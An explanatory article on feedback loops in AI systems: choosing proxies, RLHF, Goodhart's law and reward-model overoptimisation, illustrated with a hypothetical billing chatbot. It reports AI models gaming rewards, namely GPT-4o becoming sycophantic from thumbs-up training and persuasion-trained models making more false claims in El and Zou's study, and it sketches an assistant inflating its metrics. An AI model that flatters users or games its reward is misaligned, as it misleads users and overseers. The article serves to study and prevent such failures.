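# Designing feedback loops for AI systems: what to optimise, how to collect feedback and when human judgement is required

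## What is a feedback loop in an AI system?

An AI system has a feedback loop when information about the results of its outputs changes what it does next. A chatbot whose makers train it on users' ratings has one. So does a video site that ranks clips by what people watched yesterday, or a hospital alarm whose threshold staff raise after too many false warnings. The information may come from people or from a program, and it may take effect within seconds or after a year.

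Most AI systems optimise something, which means they favour the outputs that score highest on some number. Optimising a poorly chosen number can cause harm. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and researchers, gives the example of a scheduling system that maximises efficiency and so gives workers erratic shifts. The system still scores well because its score doesn't account for the harm to workers.

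### One full cycle

Suppose a telephone company puts a chat assistant, built on a language model, on its website to answer customers' questions about their bills, such as why the March charge went up or when a discount ends. The company's goal is the outcome that it and its customers want, which is that the customer gets a true answer, understands it, and pays exactly what they owe. The company can't read this outcome directly from its logs, so it picks a measure, or proxy, which is a quantity it can record that stands in for the goal. The target is the measure, or combination of measures, that the company trains or tunes the assistant to increase.

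Scores can come from raters or automatic graders. A rater is a person who judges outputs, and developers use those judgements in training or testing. An automatic grader is a program, a test suite or an AI model that scores outputs without a person. For example, if a customer asks for their account balance, a short program can compare the assistant's figure with the one in the billing database. A reward that comes from this kind of automatic check is called a verifiable reward. There is no such check for whether the assistant explained a part-month charge clearly.

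The learning system receives the score as a reward, a number assigned to an output or action, and learns to increase it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive more reward. For the billing assistant, this might mean drafting several replies to one question. Each reply gets a number, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal settings so that replies like the high-scoring ones come up more often. The program repeats this for many thousands of questions.

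Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards qualities such as clarity or tact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arose in areas where designing a reward function is hard, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book gives the example of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one poem to another, though neither is the correct answer. In RLHF, developers use a trained model instead of a formula. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the steps. First, a language model produces candidate answers, and people compare them in pairs and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher predicted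 scores.

How often people give feedback varies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. Offline RLHF avoids the time and expense of collecting more comparisons, but it uses human judgement only once. The assistant trains on what people preferred among earlier answers, and no rater sees the new kinds of answer that training produces.

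After training the assistant, the company deploys it. Customers ask things that no rater had thought of, rate some of the replies, and phone the company when they don't understand a reply. The company can use all of this new data in the next round of training.

### Where feedback enters

Feedback enters at three points: training, the choice of which version to release, and use. A company that builds five versions and releases the one with the highest test score is optimising, though this is easy to overlook because the choice doesn't change the model itself. The company may test the versions on a fixed set of questions or run an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to different customers and compares the results.

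OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, involved all three points. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Its training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI conceded that such clicks can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI had run test sets, expert spot checks, safety evaluations, and A/B tests that tracked engagement time and thumbs, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI. The test sets mostly looked good, and the few users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI withdrew the update only once it was in general use. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it then promised changes to training, broader evaluations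 and more ways for users to try a model before launch.

In that account, thumbs clicks were part of both the reward and the test that helped clear the model for release. If training has taught a model to collect approval, a test that counts approval is unlikely to expose the problem. Developers can guard against this with a held-out check, a measurement of the goal that they don't use in training or in choosing between versions. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the telephone company never trains on its auditor's verdicts but always releases the version the auditor scored highest, the score becomes part of the selection, and the company needs another check to find out how customers are really doing.

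### Four measures for the billing assistant

The telephone company has four measures within easy reach. Each could rise while customers get worse service.

- Conversations closed: the count goes up if the assistant ends chats early, or if customers give up halfway and the software files an abandoned chat as a finished one.
- Thumbs-up ratings: customers rate the chat as it ends, so a promised refund earns a thumbs-up whether or not the money ever appears on the next bill.
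- No repeat contact within 30 days: silence may mean a settled question, but it may also mean that the customer paid a wrong charge without noticing, could not face another chat, or moved to a competitor.
- Correctness as judged by an auditor: an auditor who compares transcripts with the price list will pass a reply that recites the tariff accurately and never explains this customer's charge. The score also rises if the assistant sends every hard case to the phone queue, because then only easy ones reach the auditor.

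These measures are still reasonable. Thumbs-up ratings probably correlate fairly well with good service before anyone trains the assistant on them, but the correlation tends to weaken once they become a target (Goodhart's law). A thumbs-up arrives in seconds and is free, while the repeat-contact figure takes a month and an audit takes staff time. A training process that needs many scores will therefore tend to rely on thumbs-up ratings, even though a customer who has just left the chat can't yet know whether the next bill will be right.

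### The fast loop and the revision loop

Two loops can respond to disappointing results. In the fast loop, the system adjusts to its score, perhaps thousands of times a day, without any check on whether the score is a good one. In the much slower revision loop, people examine the results and change the target itself. For example, when thumbs-up ratings fall, the fast loop shifts the assistant towards replies that get more thumbs-ups. But if ratings rise while complaints about nonexistent refunds pile up, someone at the company has to decide to give ratings less weight.

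Retraining the reward model on new comparisons is still part of the fast loop if the raters answer the same question as before. The retraining updates the model, but nobody has checked whether "which reply do you prefer?" was the right question to ask about a phone bill.

Facebook's change to its News Feed in 2017 and 2018 is a public example of revision, reconstructed in the Partnership on AI post (Facebook is one of the partnership's funders). The ranking system had relied on signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Late in 2017 the company published a summary of research suggesting that passive scrolling may leave people feeling worse, while contact with people they care about can do them good. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, then changed the product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social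 interactions". To make that measurable, Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands of users about what they had found most meaningful. It built a model to predict such interactions and added the predictions to the ranking formula, so the fast loop continued with a different number to increase.

Zuckerberg told investors that updates to Facebook's video product, related to the new target, had cut time on the site by roughly 5 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, or about 50 million hours a day. It is much less clear whether users were better off, because Facebook published no evaluation of the effect on well-being, and the supposed link between "meaningful interactions" and well-being came from earlier research on active and passive use. Users had answered the surveys but had no say in which measure the company chose.

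Revisions can also look bad at first. When YouTube began to penalise clickbait, engagement fell. According to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, which the same post cites, it recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. Anyone who had judged the revision by the old measure in its first weeks would probably have reversed it.

### Double-loop learning

Organisation theorists drew much the same distinction half a century ago, between single-loop and double-loop learning. *Revitalizing double‐loop learning in organizational contexts* (Auqui and Furlan, 2023) traces it to books that Chris Argyris and Donald Schön published in 1974 and 1978. They used "learning" to mean detecting and correcting errors, where an error is a mismatch between what people intended and what happened. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains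 the two kinds with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Turning the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, while questioning whether 68 degrees is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

Argyris and Schön (1996) give two business examples in *Organizational Learning II*. When inspectors report a defective product and engineers change the production method, the firm learns in a single loop because its standard of quality does not change. The harder case is a chemical firm that sets up a research division to grow. The division's inventions would push the firm into consumer goods, a business it does not know, and the managers discover that they also want predictable operations. Running the division more efficiently only sharpens the conflict, so the managers have to work out how much growth they want and what they would give up for it. Similarly, when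 developers improve the training of an AI system whose target is wrong, the system moves further in a direction that nobody wanted.

Argyris and Schön say they borrowed the distinction from *Design for a Brain*, a 1952 book by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Ashby wanted to know the minimum a system needs to learn and adapt. *Design for a self-regenerating organization* (Geoghegan and Pangaro, 2008) describes his answer, which was two feedback loops. The first adjusts behaviour from moment to moment, as when a kitten shifts its distance from a fire to keep warm without burning. The second tracks whether "essential variables", those closely tied to survival, have left their safe limits. If they have, the system drops its whole pattern of behaviour and tries others until the variables settle.

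Ashby's second loop works by trial and error and does not require anyone to reflect on values, whereas Argyris and Schön included that reflection. Ashby's second loop also has its own source of information, a feature that carries over well to AI. A company that watches only its target is unlikely to notice that the target is a bad one. It needs a measure of how customers are faring that training and selection have not already pushed up, and a held-out check provides one.

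Double-loop learning is not always better than single-loop learning. Robinson points out in the encyclopaedia entry *Single and Double Loop Learning* that some errors need only a change of action. If the billing assistant quotes last year's late fee, the company should correct the price list and keep the target. A revised target may also be worse than the old one, and Argyris and Schön themselves said that changed values need judging case by case.

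Robinson also reports that double-loop learning is rare. Errors are hard to spot where outcomes are hard to measure, people notice evidence that confirms what they already believe, and they avoid questions that might embarrass them. Argyris thought that information systems could make matters worse, since firms build them, along with their quality controls and audits, to keep work within existing policy. He described a large newspaper whose top managers were bitter rivals and asked for a tighter financial system, hoping it would help. A year later some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system. This is one consultant's account of one client, and *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed, notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on their own models of why people resist this kind of learning. Still, the case is a reason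 not to expect a more detailed dashboard to replace a revision loop.

### Three design decisions

A company that builds a loop like the billing assistant's must settle three things. The first is what to optimise, including which measures to use, how to combine them and who should benefit. The second is where the feedback comes from, which could be customers, paid raters, an auditor, a program that checks figures or another AI model. The third is what people must still decide, from a single disputed refund to the choice of target.

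## How should designers decide what to optimise?

Designers usually cannot record their goal directly, so they have to choose a measure that they can record. Several measures may look equally good at this stage because they all correlate with the goal and with one another, but the choice between them can determine who gets help.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. Hospitals want to find the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so the industry assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Need is also hard to record,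 so the software predicted each patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would on average be equally ill:

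E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, White]

Instead, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor, so this count is itself a proxy for health, but blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

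The score looked fair as a predictor of cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median. But cost did not reflect need equally well for both groups. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on possible reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The software did not use race as an input, but it ranked Black patients too low for their needs because it accurately predicted their lower costs.

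To gauge the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models on the same data by the same method, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

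| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones, so a designer who compared only their accuracy would have little reason to prefer one. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

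The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried changing only the software's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion had much less effect. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

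### A measure that moved the wrong way

Medical cost at least tends to rise with illness. Some other measures predict an outcome well, but the outcome gets worse when people act to improve the measure. After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) therefore tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives.

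According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989 and tried to suppress their extra beats with one of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

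Every patient in this comparison had already done well on the measure. A designer whose target was "fewer extra beats" would have chosen the drugs, and more heart recordings would only have supported that choice. The extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, or the drugs may have done harm through some other effect. Either way, a designer cannot tell from a correlation in past records how changing the measure will affect the goal. To find out, the designer needs an experiment that records the goal itself. For example, before the telephone company trains its billing assistant to reduce repeat calls, it could try the change on a random half of its customers and audit everyone's next bill.

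### Rewarding only part of a job

Even a sound measure may cover only part of what the designers want. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who do several tasks, only some of which can be measured. A teacher, for instance, can raise test scores and encourage curiosity, but only the scores are easy to put in a contract.

Suppose a worker spends t₁ hours on a measured task and t₂ hours on an unmeasured one, and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each hour's worth of measured output. In the simplest version of the model, the worker cares only about the total hours, t₁ + t₂, and is willing to work 40 hours a week without a bonus. If b is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will split the week however the employer asks. If b is even slightly above zero, the worker can earn b more, without working longer, by moving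 an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, so t₂ falls to zero. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay no bonus. In versions where hours on one task do not substitute perfectly for hours on the other, some bonus is worth paying, but a smaller one than if the measured task were the whole job.

A language model does not get tired or earn a wage, so the result applies to it only by analogy. But replies have limited length, and a reply that does more of what the reward measures often does less of something else. If the telephone company rewards short chats and doesn't measure whether customers understood the answer, training is likely to cut explanations. The company can look for a measure of understanding or, if it can't find one, accept longer conversations by giving less weight to short chats or training for fewer steps.

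Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing work between people, so that one job combines easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another combines hard-to-measure tasks with weak incentives. The telephone company could likewise train one model hard on looking up balances, where a program can check every figure, and train another only lightly on explaining charges.

### Weighted sums and limits

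Most designers end up with several measures and have to combine them. They can multiply each by a weight and add the results, or maximise one and set limits on the others. Suppose the telephone company has three versions of its assistant and scores them by giving equal weight to thumbs-up ratings and the share of replies an auditor finds correct.

| Version | Thumbs-up ratings | Correct replies | Equal-weight score |
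|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 97% | 83.5 |
| B | 78% | 95% | 86.5 |
| C | 92% | 85% | 88.5 |

Using the weighted sum, the company selects version C, which gets 15 replies in 100 wrong. With equal weights, a one-point gain in approval fully offsets a one-point loss in accuracy, so C's 14-point lead over B in thumbs-ups outweighs its ten extra wrong replies per 100. If the company instead maximises thumbs-ups among versions with at least 95 per cent of replies correct, it selects B.

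Weights of 0.4 on thumbs-ups and 0.6 on accuracy would also have selected B, which scores 88.2 to C's 87.8. But the next round of training might produce a version D with 96 per cent thumbs-ups and 90 per cent correct replies. D would score 92.4 under these weights, while the limit would still rule it out. Under a weighted sum, enough extra approval can always make up for some extra errors, and optimisation tends to produce versions that score higher this way.

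Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. A version with 82 per cent thumbs-ups and 91 per cent correct replies would lose to B or C under every pair of weights. A company that could accept 91 per cent accuracy would find this version by setting that as the minimum.

Limits have drawbacks too. Accuracy above the limit doesn't affect the choice, so the company would prefer a version with 95 per cent correct replies and 79 per cent thumbs-ups to one with 99 and 78 per cent. A strict limit may also leave no version to release. Measured accuracy is only an estimate: if an auditor finds 380 of 400 replies correct, the true rate could easily be two percentage points above or below 95 per cent. If the company tests enough versions, some that are below the limit will pass by luck. Auditing more replies reduces this risk, as does requiring measured accuracy to exceed the limit by a margin.

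During training, developers can enforce a limit by turning it back into a weight that changes as training proceeds. The system then maximises

thumbs-ups + λ × (accuracy − 95)

where λ is the weight. The training program raises λ while accuracy is below 95 per cent and lowers it towards zero while accuracy is above. The designers choose the acceptable error rate, and the process finds the weight needed to meet it. This is usually the easier decision to make and defend. A manager can say how many wrong answers about bills are tolerable, but would struggle to say how many thumbs-ups one wrong answer is worth.

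### What people do and what they say they want

A thumbs-up at least expresses an opinion, whereas recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see, have relied mostly on engagement, meaning clicks, comments, viewing time and similar behaviour. From 2012 to 2016, YouTube pursued a billion hours of viewing a day, according to the Partnership on AI post. Around 2015 it also began to include "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" in its target. YouTube has not said exactly what these measures are, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. Facebook relied more openly on what people said. It based its "meaningful social interactions" target on its panel's survey answers, which also covered interactions away from the site.

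Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they express in words. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why the two can differ even on a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

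Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", whose preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next one automatically, whether or not system 2 has had enough. An item is worth v on average while system 2 still wants more and nothing after that. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. From these rules, an average visit has 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted and then p/(1 − p) that they did not, so its net value is

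(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

When v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, an average visit lasts 10 items and is worth 10. At p = 0.8 it lasts 14 items and is worth 6, and at p = 0.9 it lasts 19 items and is worth only 1. Once p passes about 0.91, the value is negative and system 2, which can foresee this, stops visiting. As p rises, engagement would therefore nearly double and then collapse. Visits would also average 19 items if p stayed at zero and q rose to just under 0.95, but those visits would be worth 19. Session length alone therefore can't distinguish a much better service from one that users are about to abandon.

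The model is theoretical, and some people would dispute that the reflective self is always the real one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, looked for a gap between behaviour and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in mixed order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

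The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the answers varied), and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users liked its selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the same ranking kept people on the site longer. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to users' stated preferences overall but a poor one for political tweets, and an average over all tweets would have hidden this problem.

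Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking by stated preference, which kept the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisanship. Most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A ranking can therefore match what each user asks for and still do little for relations between users. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a good deal without the shift towards the user's own side. The simulated ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them from the engagement ranking, whereas a platform would have far more civil posts to choose from.

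### Training models to win over an audience

A language model can write something new to suit its audience, whereas a recommender system selects from what people have already written, so a language model has more opportunity to please with falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a Stanford University study, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on two messages and picked one.

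In one training method, the models learned to reproduce winning messages. In the other, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. A third model, GPT-4o, then checked messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the method that used comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had made no difference to the audience's choices.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
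|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, and nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had instructions to be truthful, but their reward depended only on the audience's choice.

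The trade-off is less consistent than the abstract suggests. Its figures for a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the rise is relative, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate after training, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly more persuasive. Training on an audience's approval often increased false claims in these experiments, but false claims were not always what won the audience over.

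The simulated audience is a serious limitation. El and Zou checked only the Llama sales result with people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Real voters and social media users might react differently. For sales, at least, the study also suggests adding an accuracy requirement to the target, since a grader can compare each claim in a pitch with the product description.

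### Field experiments with other rankings

In several large experiments with Meta, researchers replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected political polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews those results and reports a test of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X.

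Their 9,386 participants in the United States installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of these alternatives:

- a ranking that raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as judged by an automatic classifier
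- the same ranking, with insults, moral outrage and similar content pushed down
- political posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts that a language model judged would interest average members of both parties
- added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

None of the rankings used the participants' survey answers as a target, so the surveys were a held-out check. Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. A platform could apparently adopt such a ranking without losing much engagement, since active time fell by only 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

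Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. The sample leaned Democratic, and the extension did not work on phones. Effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, as Stray and colleagues expect, because people who write posts would also adapt. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar change of 2.1 points after moving polarising posts down the feed. Together with the null results from Facebook and Instagram, these findings suggest that abandoning an engagement ranking may do little by itself, and that what replaces it matters.

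### Five steps for choosing a measure

Jonathan Stray, who led that experiment, had earlier proposed a procedure for choosing and revising a measure in the Partnership on AI post. He wrote it with well-being in mind but thought that it could apply more widely. It has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of well-being, perhaps from an existing framework. The people whom the system affects should be most involved at this point.
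2. Define a proxy that the company can collect for those people and can estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced.
3. Use the proxy to judge the team that builds and runs the system.
4. Let the team decide whether to write the proxy into the system's target or improve it by other means.
5. Keep checking that the measure still suits the conditions and has no harmful side effects.

For the first step, Stray points to survey questions that psychologists have tested over decades, such as how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole, and advises product developers against inventing their own. The telephone company would learn little about its billing assistant from a question that broad, so it would need a narrower goal, such as customers understanding what they owe and paying the right amount.

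The second step rules out some otherwise good measures. When the assistant is choosing between two replies, the company can't know whether the customer will call back within 30 days. It would have to train a model to predict this from the conversation, and the model's errors would become part of the target. The fourth step allows for solutions without training. If customers keep asking about part-month charges because the bill is badly laid out, a clearer bill may help more than a better assistant.

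The third step carries its own risk, because a team that managers judge by a proxy may neglect whatever the proxy leaves out, much as Holmström and Milgrom's worker might. The managers therefore need some evidence besides the proxy at the fifth step.

### Narrow tasks or broad written standards

These methods assume that designers know roughly what a system will do, but general-purpose language models do many things, and people disagree about how broad their targets should be. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Social Europe, argues for narrow targets. He blames much recent misbehaviour on reinforcement learning with imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and test scores. Developers adjust the whole model each time they train it for coding, law or mathematics, and he suspects that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere unpredictably. He prefers applications built for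 clearly defined fields, each with simple measures that are hard to game. If a model trained for legal work does only legal work, training it to improve a legal score should not cause wider problems.

Acemoglu suspects this distortion but accepts that current models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Narrow applications would probably help contain damage and make it easier for auditors to say what a correct answer looks like. His case for simple measures is weaker. Medical cost and the number of extra heartbeats were both simple measures, and Obermeyer and colleagues reduced bias by moving to a more complicated index. The models that El and Zou trained had one task and a very simple target, and most of them still made more false claims within that task. A measure is hard to game when a system can't easily raise it without serving the goal, and simplicity does not guarantee this. The number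 of closed conversations is a very simple measure, but the billing assistant could raise it by hanging up.

Developers of general-purpose assistants have tended to choose broad targets. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, long documents that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. Developers who use such a document as a training target have to turn it into scores that training can increase. Human raters or an AI model can read a reply alongside the relevant passages and judge how well it complies, or compare two replies and choose the better one. The system then learns to satisfy the grader's interpretation of the text, which may differ from what the developer intended.

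A written standard can cover situations that no measure was designed for. If a customer mentions that the account holder has just died, accuracy and thumbs-up ratings give the billing assistant little guidance, but an instruction to treat distressed customers with care and not to press them for payment applies directly. Publishing the standard also lets outsiders criticise it, which they cannot do with YouTube's measure of satisfaction. However, broad instructions can conflict, as when a kind reply would leave out an unwelcome fact, and graders may resolve the conflict differently. A model may also learn phrases that sound caring to a grader but do not help the customer.

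The telephone company can follow most of Acemoglu's advice, because billing is a limited subject and a program can check many of the answers. It would still need a page or two of written standards for explanations and difficult conversations, and it could count a serious breach as a failure however high the ratings. The makers of a general assistant can't list in advance everything that people will ask of it, so they need a broad standard and graders who can apply it reliably.

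## Why does a useful measure fail when it is optimised?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, claimed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin (1996).

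The damage from optimising a measure varies widely, although the later version makes failure sound certain and complete. Optimisation may deliver half the apparent gain, deliver none of it, or leave people worse off than before. The outcome depends on how the measure differs from the goal and on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for outputs that score well.

### Four mechanisms

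*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out in 2018 to explain Goodhart's law.

- Regressional: the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the top scorers owe part of their scores to something else. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets very tall players, but probably not the best ones.
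- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so beyond it. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Customers who understand their phone bills seldom call about them. If the telephone company hides its phone number, calls will fall and nobody will understand their bill any better.
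- Adversarial: someone with other aims games the measure. A contractor who earns a fee for each closed conversation can file abandoned chats as closed.

Several of these failures can affect one target at once. The regressional kind is the easiest to predict, because a designer who knows roughly how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because it may not show up in data from the usual range.

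### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the billing assistant drafts 100 replies to a question and the company sends the one with the highest score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest model of such a choice:

measure = goal + error

Suppose the true quality of the replies and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The measure is their sum, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

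How good is that reply really? For normal, independent errors, Gao and colleagues give the average quality of replies with a score of m as

m × variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the error)

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is only about 1.8 and the other half of its score is error. If the error had four times the variance of the goal, the winner would score about 5.6, but its true quality would be only 1.1.

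More selection still helps in this model, as the table shows for equal variances.

| Replies to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The company would be disappointed if it expected a reply to be as good as its score, but it would never do better by choosing a lower-scoring reply. Once it knows the variances, it can halve its forecasts and keep choosing the highest-scoring reply. This is the mild form of Goodhart's law, and it depends on the error being normally distributed and unrelated to quality.

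### When a few errors are enormous

Some errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. A reward model would have heavy-tailed error if it scored most replies roughly right but gave a few odd ones far too high a score.

Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. One reply in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. True quality still follows the normal distribution. The next table compares the average true quality of the top-scoring replies under the two kinds of error.

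| Replies selected | True quality, normal error | True quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With normally distributed error, a very high score usually requires both a good reply and a favourable error. With heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error, which can happen to a good reply or a bad one. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for huge errors and almost ignores quality, and this problem gets worse as selection gets stricter. *On Goodhart's law* similarly reports that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, higher scores among the top scores go with lower quality.

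In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the title phrase for cases where the score rises without limit but the outcome is no better than without optimisation. They prove that this happens when a process selects every output scoring above a rising threshold and the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the threshold does.

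### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers who use RLHF usually try to limit such failures by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL

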